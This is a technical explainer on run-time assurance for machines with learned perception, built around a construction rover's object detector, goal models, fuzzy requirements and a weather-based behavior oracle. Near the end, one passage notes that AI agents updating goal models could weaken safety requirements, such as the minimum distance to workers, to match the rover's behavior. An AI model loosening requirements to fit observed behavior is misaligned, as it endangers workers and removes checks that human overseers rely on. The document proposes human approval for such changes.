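# Run-time assurance of safety-critical systems with machine-learning components

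## What run-time assurance is and why learned components need it

Run-time assurance keeps a machine safe while it operates by using a monitoring system that watches the machine and intervenes when a safety condition may fail. Engineers use it when they cannot prove in advance that the machine's main controls will always behave well. They usually cannot prove this for a learned component, whose behavior comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Cars, drones and mobile robots now use such components, often to interpret camera images.

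A small autonomous rover on a construction site might use a learned object detector to find people in its camera images so that it can avoid them. If its developers trained the detector mostly on images from clear days, it might miss people standing in dust raised by a truck dumping gravel. It would still return an answer for every image, in the same format as before. The rover needs a way to tell when its detector has become unreliable and to switch to a safer action, such as slowing down or stopping, before it reaches anyone.

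### Object detectors and recall

An object detector takes in a camera image and outputs a list of detections, each with a label, such as "pedestrian", and a bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains all of the object's pixels. An empty list means only that the detector found nothing, and somebody may still be there.

Recall, the standard measure of missed objects, is the share of objects present that the detector finds. If a set of test images contains 20 people and the detector finds 17 of them, its recall is 17/20, or 85%. Precision, which measures false detections, is the share of detections that are correct. If the same detector also labels a cement mixer as a person, 17 of its 18 detections are correct and its precision is about 94%. Recall matters more for a slow rover among workers, because a missed person may be killed, while a false detection causes an unnecessary stop.

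A detector's recall depends on the images used to test it. Langford's (2022) doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, reports recall for three detectors that share one basic network design. Recall was 88% on KITTI, a public benchmark of driving scenes, and 74% on a far larger set from the self-driving-car company Waymo, with 158,081 training images. On a small rover whose detector looked for people and deer, recall was 94.8%, so the detector missed about one object in nineteen. Langford measured the rover's recall on 500 images kept out of training, but they came from the same controlled test environment as the 2,000 training images. The score is therefore a fair estimate of how well the detector works in that environment, but it does not predict how well it would work in dust.

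### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

Developers should also test the detector in dust, but nobody can list all the conditions that a rover will meet. Dust varies in thickness and color, it can combine with low sun or a scratched lens, and the people behind it crouch, carry things and wear different clothes.

Testers can check each part of ordinary software against a written description of what it should do. A learned component has no such description, so its training examples serve as the specification, as the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. No training set can include every image the component might receive, so this specification is always incomplete. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that an image between two training examples will get an answer between theirs.

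Networks break this assumption in ways that may not show up in a test score. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Training also tends to favor common cases, because a network can reach a low average error while doing badly on rare ones. If dust is rare in both the training and test images, poor performance in dust will barely change the overall score.

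It would help to detect reliably when an input falls outside the network's training data, but existing methods have difficulty doing this. One reason is that "covered by the training data" has no clear meaning for images. As the National Academies committee points out, every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so there is no obvious boundary. Another reason is that a network learns only the features its training task requires, such as those that separate cars from pedestrians. If a new kind of object differs from the familiar ones in a respect that never varied during training, the network can represent it the same way as a familiar object, so its representation gives no sign that it is new.

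Engineers can build a separate novelty detector for this purpose, but it has the same weakness. Its validity depends on whether the training data varied in all the ways that matter, and the National Academies committee concludes that nobody can check this before deployment. This is a problem for run-time assurance, which often relies on learned monitors.

More training data is the other natural remedy, and it often helps. Langford added simulated rain, haze and poor lighting to training images, and the resulting detectors coped better with those conditions. But no amount of data helps when dust hides a person completely, because the image then contains no trace of that person. The system needs another kind of sensor or has to drive more carefully. Langford calls a system robust if noise in its surroundings affects it little, and resilient if it can adapt when conditions make one of its parts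 fail. Run-time assurance is mostly meant to provide resilience, whereas training improves robustness.

### Known unknowns and approved operating conditions

Fog is a good example of what Langford calls a known unknown. Developers know what fog looks like and can add it to existing pictures, but they do not know in advance what a given fog will do to a given detector. His main illustration is a raindrop on the camera lens. A short list of numbers, *g*, describes the drop's position, radius and blur, and a program *T* draws that drop onto a clear image *x* to produce a new image:

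x′ = T(g, x)

Raindrops can hide a car from the detector, though some have no effect. In one KITTI street scene with simulated rain, the detector found both the car and the cyclist when the rain was light but missed the cyclist when it was heavier. Developers can generate as many such images as they like and record the result for each, so they can find the conditions in which the detector fails. They can also use the results to train a behavior oracle, a second network that predicts from the current image how well the detector will perform.

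Designers cannot simulate a condition that nobody foresaw. A monitor trained to recognize fog and rain may not react to something its designers never imagined. The National Academies committee calls environments that nobody has fully mapped or modeled "open worlds" and considers encounters with novelty there inevitable. It advises responding to uncertainty with extra margin, such as lower speed and more distance, then collecting data on the new condition and retraining.

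Developers can reduce the risk of surprises by restricting where and when the system may run. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as place, time and weather, for which they designed the system and in which it may operate. For example, a driver-assistance system might be approved only for freeways, in daytime and in good weather. The car could enforce those limits by using satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to check for darkness or fog. However, if the camera check is itself a learned component, it will make mistakes too.

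Staying within the approved conditions does not guarantee that the training data covered them. Approval for "dry weather, daytime" on a construction site includes the dust behind every truck, which may be far outside the training data of the rover's detector. A conventional fault check, which looks for a dead sensor or a missing signal, would not detect this problem because nothing on the rover has broken. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 addresses hazards of this kind, in which a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities.

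The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes on public roads in conditions similar to the dust cloud. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Tesla cars running the company's Full Self-Driving software. The agency opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions it described as including sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The software relies on cameras alone, and Tesla had already given it a system for detecting degraded camera performance. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update to the degradation detector might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, so these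 are concerns and not yet final findings. They suggest that a monitor gives little protection if it misses the condition or responds too late.

### Why an accurate component does not make a safe system

Learned detectors are still far from accurate enough to make run-time assurance unnecessary. The National Academies report lists the best image classifier as 97.0% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The classifier's 3% error rate is 30 million times that baseline.

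The comparison is loose. ImageNet counts errors per picture, whereas civil aviation counts catastrophic failures per flight hour, and a detector that misses a person in one video frame may well find the same person in the next. The committee was also describing the field as of the end of 2024. But a classifier with a tenth of the errors would still miss the target by a factor of three million, and the committee judges that existing machine-learning methods cannot reach it by themselves. Engineers therefore have to build a system that meets its target even though the learned component does not. They might add radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) for when the camera fails, or have the component report its uncertainty case by case. The system can also act to reduce its uncertainty. If a car cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead, it can slow down and move closer until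 the image is good enough.

Making a system safer doesn't always require making its parts more reliable. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, gives the example of a pressure tank. Thicker walls make a rupture less likely. But a safeguard that acts when the pressure gets too high can make the tank safe with thinner, less reliable walls, because it keeps the pressure from reaching the point where the walls would fail. Improving a model's accuracy is like thickening the walls. It makes mistakes rarer, but each one that remains can do as much harm as before.

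The learned component still needs to perform well. A rover with a poor detector would stay parked all day, and the National Academies committee also wants learned components to hold a verified level of accuracy throughout their approved conditions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, likewise presents run-time assurance as an addition to some existing confidence in the main controller, rather than a substitute for it.

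### The four parts of a design

Designs for run-time assurance vary a great deal, but every one of them needs four parts:

- A checkable requirement expresses a safety condition in quantities that the machine can measure. Developers may derive it from a goal model, a tree that breaks the system's top requirement down into smaller ones.
- A monitor judges, during operation, whether a component is reliable at the moment or whether the system is close to an unsafe state.
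- A fallback is the behavior that the system adopts when it can no longer trust the component.
- A switching rule determines when the fallback takes over and when normal operation may resume.

On the rover, the requirement might be to keep enough distance from people to stop in time. The monitor would estimate the detector's recall in the current haze, and the fallback would be to slow down or halt. The switching rule would set how low the estimate may drop before the rover slows down or halts, and how long the air must stay clear before the rover speeds up again.

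Run-time assurance is appealing largely because these parts are separate from the component they guard. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking the safety mechanism does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check after each update to that controller. Verifying a rover's braking is far easier than verifying a network with millions of parameters.

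### Where the idea came from

The best-known early example of run-time assurance is a flight control system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US F-16 fighters in the fall of 2014. It projects the aircraft's path in a recovery maneuver and compares that path with stored terrain data. If the path is about to meet the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case, but Hobbs and colleagues treat the arrangement as the same one that engineers now want to put around learned controllers. One common form is the Simplex architecture,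 which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple verified one.

This approach transfers less directly to learned perception. Auto GCAS relies on terrain data and on instruments that measure the aircraft's own motion, and both must be right. If the navigation unit failed, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so separate integrity checks guard against that. In the dust cloud, the information about where people are comes from the component that is in doubt. A monitor that checked only the rover's distance to detected people would measure a safe distance even if the component had missed someone nearby.

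Self-adaptive software, which reconfigures itself as conditions change, developed largely apart from flight control. It was originally meant to keep complicated computer systems working toward their objectives without constant human attention. Its standard design is the MAPE-K loop, which Langford credits to the computer scientists Kephart and Chess. In this loop, the software monitors a system, analyzes its state, plans a change and executes it, using shared knowledge throughout.

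Research on learned components in safety-critical machines picked up in the late 2010s, partly through Assured Autonomy, a program of the US military research agency DARPA. One obstacle was civil aviation certification, under which engineers are expected to specify and verify a component's behavior completely before it operates. Under the DARPA program, Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota to build run-time monitors for learned components. In a demonstration based on a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing, the team introduced a simulated defect into a learned component, and the monitoring system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Researchers at Michigan State University combined the MAPE-K loop with behavior oracles in a framework called MoDALAS and tried it on the small rover with the 94.8% detector.

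## Writing safety requirements that the running system can check

A rover cannot directly measure whether it is moving around a site safely, so it has to check conditions on quantities it can measure, such as its speed or its distance from the nearest object. MoDALAS takes these conditions from a goal model, which it evaluates repeatedly while the rover drives. A mistake in the model can therefore do as much harm as a mistake in the code. The published model for the rover contains a few instructive mistakes.

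### Goals, agents and obstacles

MoDALAS goal models follow KAOS (Knowledge Acquisition in Automated Specification), a notation that requirements engineers have used since the early 1990s. The rover's top goal, G1, is to navigate its environment. Goals branch into subgoals through AND or OR refinements. Under an AND refinement, the rover has to meet every subgoal. For example, it has enough braking power (G20) only if the friction reading is high enough (G21) and the tire pressure is right (G22). Under an OR refinement, one subgoal is enough, so the rover can sense its surroundings with its lidar or its camera. Engineers keep refining until they can make a single component, which KAOS calls an agent, responsible for each goal at the bottom of the tree.

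Subgoals usually guarantee the goal above them only under certain assumptions about the world. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, give the example of a car that must let pedestrians cross the road safely. A learned perception component is responsible for detecting the crossing, and a braking component is responsible for stopping there. Together they achieve the top goal only if the crossing is visible. Requirements engineers write this relationship as

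D, S ⊨ R

which means that wherever the assumptions D hold, a system that behaves according to its specification S meets the requirements R. In thick fog D fails, and the car may drive through the crossing with nothing broken.

KAOS also models obstacles, which are events that threaten a goal and need not involve a physical object in the rover's path. The rover's model has two, a degraded object detector (O1) and a compromised one (O2). The behavior oracle provides evidence for each by assigning the current image to category 0 (little impact), 1 (degraded) or 2 (compromised), depending on how much recall it predicts the detector will lose.

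Engineers resolve an obstacle in a goal model by attaching another goal to it. Goal G17 resolves O1 by requiring the rover to slow down and keep a greater distance from objects. Goal G16 resolves O2 by requiring the rover to carry out a fail-safe procedure, such as halting. This suits a learned component well because the developers can specify how the detector may fail and what the rover must then do, without having to claim that the detector always works.

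### From a tree to a formula

Engineers make the tree checkable by attaching a utility function to each goal and goal-model obstacle that the software must evaluate. A utility function takes measured values and returns a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how fully the rover meets the goal. The simplest kind returns only 0 or 1. For example, goal G14 has the function object_dist >= 0.8, which returns 1 when the rover is at least 0.8 (presumably meters) from any object and 0 when it is closer.

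The software then goes through the tree from the top and joins these functions into one logical expression. AND and OR refinements become AND and OR. Each goal-model obstacle becomes an IF–THEN clause, with the obstacle after IF and its resolution after THEN. Langford prints the full expression for the rover. Apart from checks that the planner, satellite positioning and sensors are working, it sets these limits on distance and speed:

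| Situation | Minimum distance (m) | Maximum speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian detected | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Pedestrian detected | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Detector degraded (O1) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Detector compromised (O2) | no separate limit | 0 |

Suppose the rover passes a stack of bricks at a distance of 0.9 meters and a speed of 0.3 m/s, with no pedestrian in view. It is within the normal limits. The clause for O1 reads

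IF category = 1 THEN (distance ≥ 1.0 AND speed ≤ 0.2)

and in clear air it is true automatically, because its IF part is false. Then a truck raises dust and the behavior oracle changes its output to category 1. The rover is now too close and too fast, so the clause is false, and so is the whole expression. That result prompts MoDALAS to look for a stored reconfiguration that will make the expression true again. The software can also see which clause failed, and so which kind of change it needs.

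The limits for pedestrians look wrong. According to the table, the rover may pass a person faster and closer than it may pass a stack of bricks. Somebody probably swapped two lines. The printed expression also has no clause for braking, although the goal model has a branch for it. Software would evaluate this expression without reporting an error, because it is valid logic.

Swapping the lines back would make the pedestrian limits the stricter ones, but the rover would still apply them only when its detector has found a pedestrian. Anyone the detector misses would get the looser limits. It would be safer to apply the pedestrian limits by default and loosen them only in places where people cannot be.

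### Requirements that the rover may meet in part

A limit such as 0.8 meters is easy to check, but 0.79 meters then counts as a complete failure. That is too strict for some requirements, because sensors are noisy and a system that reconfigures itself at every small deviation will get little work done.

RELAX is a language for writing requirements, some of which a system may meet only in part. It keeps the word SHALL for requirements that must hold and adds phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE and AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO for those that allow some flexibility. The engineer also records the source of the uncertainty. ENV names the relevant property of the environment, MON names what the system can monitor, and REL describes how the two are related. A fourth label, DEP, records how relaxed and fixed requirements depend on each other.

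Langford gives the example of a vehicle that SHALL detect obstacles within 10 meters. When the vehicle is moving at less than 10 m/s, he relaxes this to detecting them AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE to 10 meters, because a slower vehicle has more time to react. Detection at 8 meters is then acceptable.

The example shows why a relaxed requirement needs its own safety calculation. If the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², roughly what a car can do on dry pavement, it needs about 7.1 meters to stop from 10 m/s. Detection at 8 meters would leave it less than a tenth of a second to react. It needs only 1.8 meters to stop from 5 m/s. The idea is sound, but a speed limit of 5 m/s would be much easier to defend than one of 10 m/s.

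RELAX uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. AND and OR then need new definitions, and MoDALAS uses the most common ones:

- A AND B scores the minimum of the two scores.
- A OR B scores the maximum.

If every score is 0 or 1, these rules give the same answers as ordinary logic. When the software needs a final yes or no, it compares the score with a threshold. A fuzzy score of 0.8 for tire pressure describes how close the pressure is to its target. It is not a probability, so it does not mean that the tires have an 80% chance of working.

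### The braking goal in numbers

Langford demonstrates RELAX on the rover's braking goal, G20. The friction goal, G21, scores 1 when the sensor reads at least 2 newtons and falls in a straight line to 0 at 1.5 newtons. Between those values the score for a reading *f* is

u(f) = (f − 1.5) / 0.5

Extra friction does no harm, so this scale has only one sloping side. Tire pressure can be too high as well as too low. Its goal, G22, scores 1 at 221 kilopascals (kPa) and falls to 0 at 14 kPa on either side, which makes the graph a triangle. For a pressure *p* within that range,

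u(p) = 1 − |p − 221| / 14

In the demonstration, the friction sensor reads 1.9 newtons, which the formula scores as 0.8 (0.799 in the results). Tire pressure scores 0.95. G20 is an AND goal, so it takes the smaller score, 0.799. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the rover continues. The strict version of the model requires a friction of 2 newtons and a pressure of 221 kPa. Under that version, both goals score 0 and the whole model fails, so the rover might call a human supervisor because of sensor noise.

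This comparison is a little unfair, because no engineer would demand exactly 221 kPa and a strict requirement can include a tolerance. Once the software applies the 0.5 threshold, the relaxed goal is equivalent to a strict one with wider limits, with friction above 1.75 newtons and pressure between 214 and 228 kPa. The fuzzy version also gives a score, so if the pressure score drifts from 0.95 to 0.6 over a week, a mechanic can see that a tire is losing air even though the rover still meets the goal.

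### Thresholds, and requirements nobody should relax

Langford leaves the threshold to a domain expert, which is reasonable, but the expert needs some basis for choosing it, because a threshold of 0.5 could be harmless on one machine and deadly on another. For braking, physics provides that basis. Braking distance is inversely proportional to braking force, so with friction at 1.75 newtons instead of 2, the rover needs a seventh more distance to stop. At 0.3 m/s, even gentle braking at 1 m/s² stops it within 4.5 centimeters. A seventh more is less than a centimeter, which hardly matters when the rover keeps 0.8 meters away from obstacles. A car at 20 m/s needs about 29 meters to stop, and the same relaxation would add 4 meters.

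Taking the minimum also discards information. Scores of 0.6 and 1.0 give 0.6, and so do scores of 0.6 and 0.6, even though poor friction and a soft tire together could be worse than either alone. Multiplying the scores would distinguish the two cases (0.6 against 0.36), but ten goals that each score 0.9 would then come to 0.35 and fail. It is probably better to keep the minimum and have the software report separately how many goals are weak.

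The maximum has a similar weakness. If the camera stops working, "lidar OR camera" still scores 1, so the score doesn't show that the rover has lost its backup.

Some requirements should never be relaxed. Langford allows relaxation only for requirements that may lapse for a while, not for invariants, which must always hold. The engineer has to decide which requirements are invariants, because the notation cannot determine this. The stop in G16 is clearly an invariant, since a rover that cannot see must not creep forward. Langford's choice to relax braking in his example is more debatable, and is defensible mainly because the rover is so slow.

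A later goal model in the same dissertation, for another rover, goes further by including a goal that gives a fuzzy score to the number of collisions, over a range from 0 to 3. This seems to mean that the rover still gets partial credit after hitting something once. That may be acceptable for a small robot in a laboratory, but not for one among construction workers.

The top goal of that later model is met if the rover is in manual mode, or if it is in automatic mode and meets a list of conditions. The model resolves its detector obstacle simply by switching the rover to manual. But the switch meets the top goal immediately, even if nobody has taken the controls. Adding a subgoal that an operator has confirmed taking over would fix this.

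### Connecting variables to sensors

The rover can't use a variable name like object_dist until someone connects it to actual data. MoDALAS can extract all the variables from the goal model, but a person has to link each one to a property of the particular machine. This work is tedious, and mistakes in it are hard to see.

The rover's software and its written requirement evidently used different units for tire pressure. The goal model uses kilopascals, but the reading recorded in the demonstration is 31.9, which in kilopascals would mean a nearly flat tire and a score of 0. The reported score of 0.95 makes sense only in pounds per square inch, with a target of 32 and a tolerance of 2, because (31.9 − 30)/2 = 0.95. The result was correct in the demonstration, but if somebody had later changed the software to match the document, it would have scored the same reading 0 and treated the rover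 as unable to brake.

It is also unclear whether object_dist is a measured distance or a planner setting. In the braking demonstration it has the value 3.0, which looks like a measured distance. But the stored reconfiguration for a degraded detector sets object_dist to 1.0 by changing a setting in the path planner. The goal should check the measured distance. If it checks the setting, the rover meets the goal as soon as the software changes that number, even if a worker is standing right next to the rover.

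Utility functions can contain ordinary programming errors too. The dissertation's pseudocode for friction compares the reading with the tolerance of 0.5 instead of the target of 2. As printed, it gives the maximum score to a friction of 1 newton, half of what the rover needs. The reported score of 0.799 shows that the running software did not have this error. A developer could catch such errors by testing every utility function on a few readings whose correct score is obvious.

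Old data can also cause trouble, because the last distance reading from a failed sensor may look safe. Langford's later model includes goals for how often data must arrive, with minimum rates of 15 and 5 for two of its components. The model also stores the name of each agent's message channel, so engineers can see which channel each agent uses and change it when they move the model to another robot.

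### Hazards missing from the model

When the rover's expression is true, the rover meets every requirement its engineers wrote down. A hazard they did not think of has no clause, so it cannot make the expression false. Writing the logic more carefully doesn't solve this, so engineers have to look for the hazards they missed.

Bennaceur and colleagues propose a way to do that, called REAL. Software generates many driving scenarios from a grammar of pedestrians, surroundings and behaviors, and runs them in a simulator. When the car violates a requirement, engineers group the failure with similar ones and turn the group into a new obstacle in the goal model. The team tried this on an automated braking system with an off-the-shelf pedestrian detector. With weather and clothing held fixed, the detector consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, which gave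 the team the obstacle "pedestrian size too small". Fog gave them a different kind of obstacle. It undermines the assumption that pedestrians are visible, whereas the detector misses children even when they are visible in clear air.

The team could then change the system, the requirement, or the assumptions about where the system operates. One change to the system made the car brake in proportion to detection confidence once it reached 30%, and brake fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from every run to 2 of 25, without retraining. In a goal model, this graded braking would be the resolution attached to the new obstacle.

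Changing the assumptions takes less work, but it's open to abuse. REAL passes a failure on only if the scenario falls within the intended operating conditions, and people decide what those are. The team counted 50% fog as a fair test and treated extreme fog as a sign that the operating conditions needed tighter limits. That seems right, but a team under pressure could exclude awkward failures in the same way. Even with tighter limits, the car would need a monitor that recognizes extreme fog.

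Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search is complete, since it covers only the factors in the grammar. They also cannot guarantee that the cycle of finding and fixing failures will converge. But their method addresses a gap in Langford's approach. They point out that his later framework, Anunnaki, adapts the system to fit its requirements but does not use failures to revise those requirements.

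### Probabilities and deadlines

Fuzzy scores measure how close the rover is to its targets, but engineers sometimes need to know how likely a goal is to fail. For that, they can add probabilities to the goal model. Solano, Caldas and colleagues did this in *Taming Uncertainty in the Assurance Process of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) for a network of wearable medical sensors that detects emergencies in a patient. Each task at the bottom of the tree has a reliability (the probability that it succeeds), an energy use and a frequency of use. Before the system runs, their software turns the tree into formulas for overall reliability and energy use, leaving the tasks' values as unknowns. Evaluating the formula took 0.02 seconds, so the system can fill in values from monitoring and get an answer quickly during operation.

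This approach takes account of how many parts are weak. If a goal needs two tasks that fail independently, each with a reliability of 0.9, its reliability is 0.81. With ten such tasks it is 0.35. The low figure is correct, because it is unlikely that all ten will succeed. However, somebody has to estimate each probability, which is difficult, and failures are often not independent, since the same dust can block both a camera and a lidar. Unknown parts are also a problem. The medical model has a placeholder for a sensor that its designers could not specify in advance, but they left the question of how to handle it to future work.

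Engineers can also analyze a probabilistic model before the system runs. Coelho Neto (2024), in *Translating Extended Goal Models into Goal Management Controllers in PRISM*, built a tool that automatically converts goal models into input for PRISM, a program that checks whether a probabilistic system has a given property. He built it because requirements and running code drift apart when people translate one into the other by hand, as the rover's tire pressure illustrates. His notation is also more precise about OR. A plain OR leaves the order of the options open, but one of his versions lets the controller retry a preferred option a set number of times before it falls back to the next.

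Neither fuzzy scores nor probabilities deal with time, and for the rover time is important. The MoDALAS expression describes a single moment. When the detector becomes degraded, the rover is still moving at its old speed, so it violates G17 immediately. Nothing in the expression limits how long the violation may last. Temporal logic can state such a limit. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, list two versions of it, linear-time and computation-tree logic, as the usual formal languages for what a system must do. A more recent relative, signal temporal logic, works with measured quantities and clock times. In it, an engineer could write

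□ (category = 1 → ◇[0,1] speed ≤ 0.2)

The box means "always" and the diamond means "at some point within the given interval". So whenever the detector is degraded, the rover must slow to 0.2 m/s within one second. This formula allows the rover to speed up again afterward, so a careful engineer would add that it must stay slow for as long as the category remains 1. Formulas like these are precise, but they are hard for non-specialists to read, and an engineer can easily write one that differs subtly from what they meant.

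Engineers can combine the approaches. MoDALAS accepts other kinds of utility function, including probabilistic ones, and it could check simple deadlines with one more variable that counts the seconds since the detector became degraded. For the rover, it would make sense to use strict limits with deadlines for anything that protects people and to keep fuzzy scores for matters such as tire wear.

### Drafting and updating goal models with language models

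Building a goal model by hand takes a long time, and researchers have begun to use large language models for it. KAOS suits this work because its explicit AND and OR links let software check a draft for consistency. This is partly why *ArgRE* (2026), a framework for negotiating requirements between AI agents, uses KAOS.

The measured results so far are mixed. Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract goals from interviews about everyday web applications. It found 62.0% of the goals that people had found in the same interviews, and identified the passage behind each goal with 98.7% accuracy. But when it arranged the goals into a tree, human annotators judged only 72.2% of the links correct. The rover's goal model has about twenty links, so at that rate five or six would be wrong, and each wrong link would change the expression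 that the rover evaluates. Newer language models would probably do better.

*QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives each of five AI agents a separate concern, such as safety, efficiency or energy use. The agents propose requirements and criticize one another's proposals, and the software combines the results into a KAOS model. In a self-driving example, the safety agent allowed 500 milliseconds for combining sensor data, to leave time for thorough checks, while the efficiency agent allowed only 30. They settled on a fast path of 30 milliseconds for at least 99% of cases, with the slower checks running alongside it. An experienced engineer might well propose the same design, but would also ask what the 99% means. If it means that one planning cycle in a hundred may be late, then at ten cycles a second that could happen every ten seconds on average, and the requirement also has to specify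 what the car does in the meantime.

In the main result, the requirements covered 98.2% of the relevant clauses in industry standards, but a language model judged the coverage and counted clauses that were only partially satisfied. Negotiation between the agents resolved only 25% of the conflicts they detected. The software settled the rest with priority weights, which are equal by default, so safety counts for no more than energy use. Anyone using the software for a rover would need to change these weights first.

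Researchers have done much less work on keeping a goal model up to date. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Generation and Evolution of Knowledge Models*, cite a review of 228 studies on language models in model-based engineering, only two of which dealt with how engineering models change over time. They propose TrustModel, a system of AI agents that would compare a model with the running system and suggest corrections to either one. They illustrate the design with a worked example but have not yet tested it.

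In the example, a home heating system must keep the temperature between 20 and 26 °C whenever it is in automatic control. The system violates this requirement in a test when a resident cancels a manual setting at 28 °C and automatic control resumes. The agents consider either blocking the cancellation unless the temperature is within range or relaxing the requirement to give the system a set time to bring the temperature back into range. Relaxing the requirement is better. Blocking the cancellation would keep the original requirement intact, but it would also stop people from returning an overheated room to automatic control when they most need it.

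The same reasoning could be dangerous on a construction site. If the rover comes too close to a worker, one way to make the model match the rover's behavior is to reduce the required minimum distance. A tool that may propose weaker requirements needs a list of requirements it must not change, and a person should approve changes to any others. Bennaceur and colleagues likewise have people change the requirements and use software only to group the failures. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey, suggests that language models could eventually help adjust requirements while a system is running, when there may be no time for a person to review the change. MoDALAS does not allow this, because it loads the goal model at startup and keeps it fixed while the rover operates.

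## Predicting when an object detector will fail

MoDALAS uses the behavior oracle to determine which of the three categories applies while the rover is driving. Developers build the oracle before the rover goes into service, using a method called Enlil, which Langford describes in the same dissertation. Enlil adds simulated weather to ordinary images, measures how much worse the detector performs on the altered images, and trains the oracle to predict the result from an image alone.

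### The three behavior categories

Developers run the detector on a set of labeled images, then run it again on the same images with a simulated effect added, such as a dust cloud. The categories depend on how much recall the detector loses in the second run.

| Category | Loss of recall | What the rover must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, little impact | less than 5% | drive normally |
| 1, degraded | 5% or more, but less than 10% | slow down and keep a greater distance |
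| 2, compromised | more than 10% | stop |

A loss of exactly 10% belongs to no category. This will rarely happen, but software that applied these definitions literally would then not slow the rover down. Changing the last limit to "10% or more" would fix this.

Category 0, labelled "little impact", can include a considerable loss of recall. The rover's detector finds 94.8% of objects in its normal environment, so if the losses are percentage points, its recall can fall almost to 90% within category 0. It would then miss about one object in ten instead of one in nineteen. The categories also measure only the change in recall. When Langford tested Enlil on the KITTI driving images, the detector found just 70% of pedestrians and cyclists before he added any weather effects. An effect that left recall unchanged would have counted as having little impact, even though the detector still missed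 three in ten. Developers therefore need a separate requirement for recall in good conditions.

A category also does not show whether the detector worked on a particular image, because it is based on how a condition affects recall over the whole set of images. A raindrop at a certain place on the lens may hide a cyclist in one image and a patch of sky in the next, but its category is the same for both. Even under a category 0 condition, the detector may miss someone in front of the rover.

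### Searching for conditions that matter

Developers first describe the effect with a few parameters and a permitted range for each. For rainfall, these are the angle, density and intensity of the streaks, and a seed for the random number generator. Langford calls one choice of values a context. Developers also specify what to measure, define the categories and supply a program that draws the effect and runs the detector.

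Nobody can test every context, so Enlil uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the candidates it has found so far. It searches for each category separately:

1. The software creates a population of random contexts.
2. It selects some of them, recombines their parameter values and changes a few values at random.
3. It applies each new context to a sample of real images, runs the detector and measures its recall.
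4. It discards every context that falls outside the category it is looking for.
5. It compares the remaining contexts with an archive of those it has already kept, and adds the ones that differ enough.
6. It returns to step 2 until it has completed a set number of generations.

Step 5 uses a novelty score, the mean distance from a candidate to its *k* nearest neighbors in the archive:

nov(p, P, k) = (1/k) · Σ ‖p − pᵢ‖, summed over the k members pᵢ of P nearest to p

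Here *p* is a list of numbers containing the candidate's parameters and the detector's resulting performance, and *P* is the archive. If *k* is 3 and the nearest three archived contexts lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the novelty is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.25, the candidate enters the archive. Because the score measures difference rather than severity, a search for harmful rain will keep a moderate shower at an unusual angle as well as the heaviest downpour.

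A distance like this depends on the units. The seed for rainfall runs from 0 to 100, while density and intensity run from 0 to 1. Unless the software rescales them, two nearly identical showers with different seeds will count as far apart, and the archive will fill with near-duplicates.

Drawing contexts at random is an alternative, but it produces each category only as often as that category occurs. With lens flare on Waymo images, only about one random context in 59 reduced overall recall by more than 5%. Collecting 400 examples of that category would therefore take about 400 × 59 = 23,600 draws. This is close to Langford's projection of 24,233 for a balanced set of 1,200, whereas Enlil needed 1,409. The rare category can also be the harmless one, as with rainfall on KITTI images, where nearly every random context was harmful.

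Training an oracle on unbalanced examples can make it useless. When Langford trained one on 300 random raindrops on Waymo images, it recognized 99.9% of the harmless drops and none of the harmful ones. Most of the drops were harmless, so it had learned to label practically everything harmless. Avoiding this problem took about an extra hour of computing per run on one workstation, which is little time for work that developers do before the rover drives.

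### The oracle network

The oracle consists of four smaller networks in a row:

- The first isolates the interference, such as haze or a raindrop, from the rest of the image.
- The second reduces the interference to a short list of features. It uses ResNet, a common design for image recognition.
- The third estimates the parameters of the condition, such as the density of the fog.
- The fourth predicts the behavior category from those estimates.

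Langford trains the last network first, so that it learns which contexts lead to which category. He then freezes it and trains the whole chain to estimate the parameters of simulated weather. This order keeps the category labels from directly influencing which features the oracle extracts, so the features describe the weather.

The oracle outputs its estimate of the condition along with the category, so if the rover stops for no apparent reason, an engineer can check whether a pale wall caused the oracle to estimate thick fog. However, the category depends only on the estimated parameters. Fog of a given density may hide a distant worker completely but leave a nearby truck in plain view, and the oracle cannot account for this difference.

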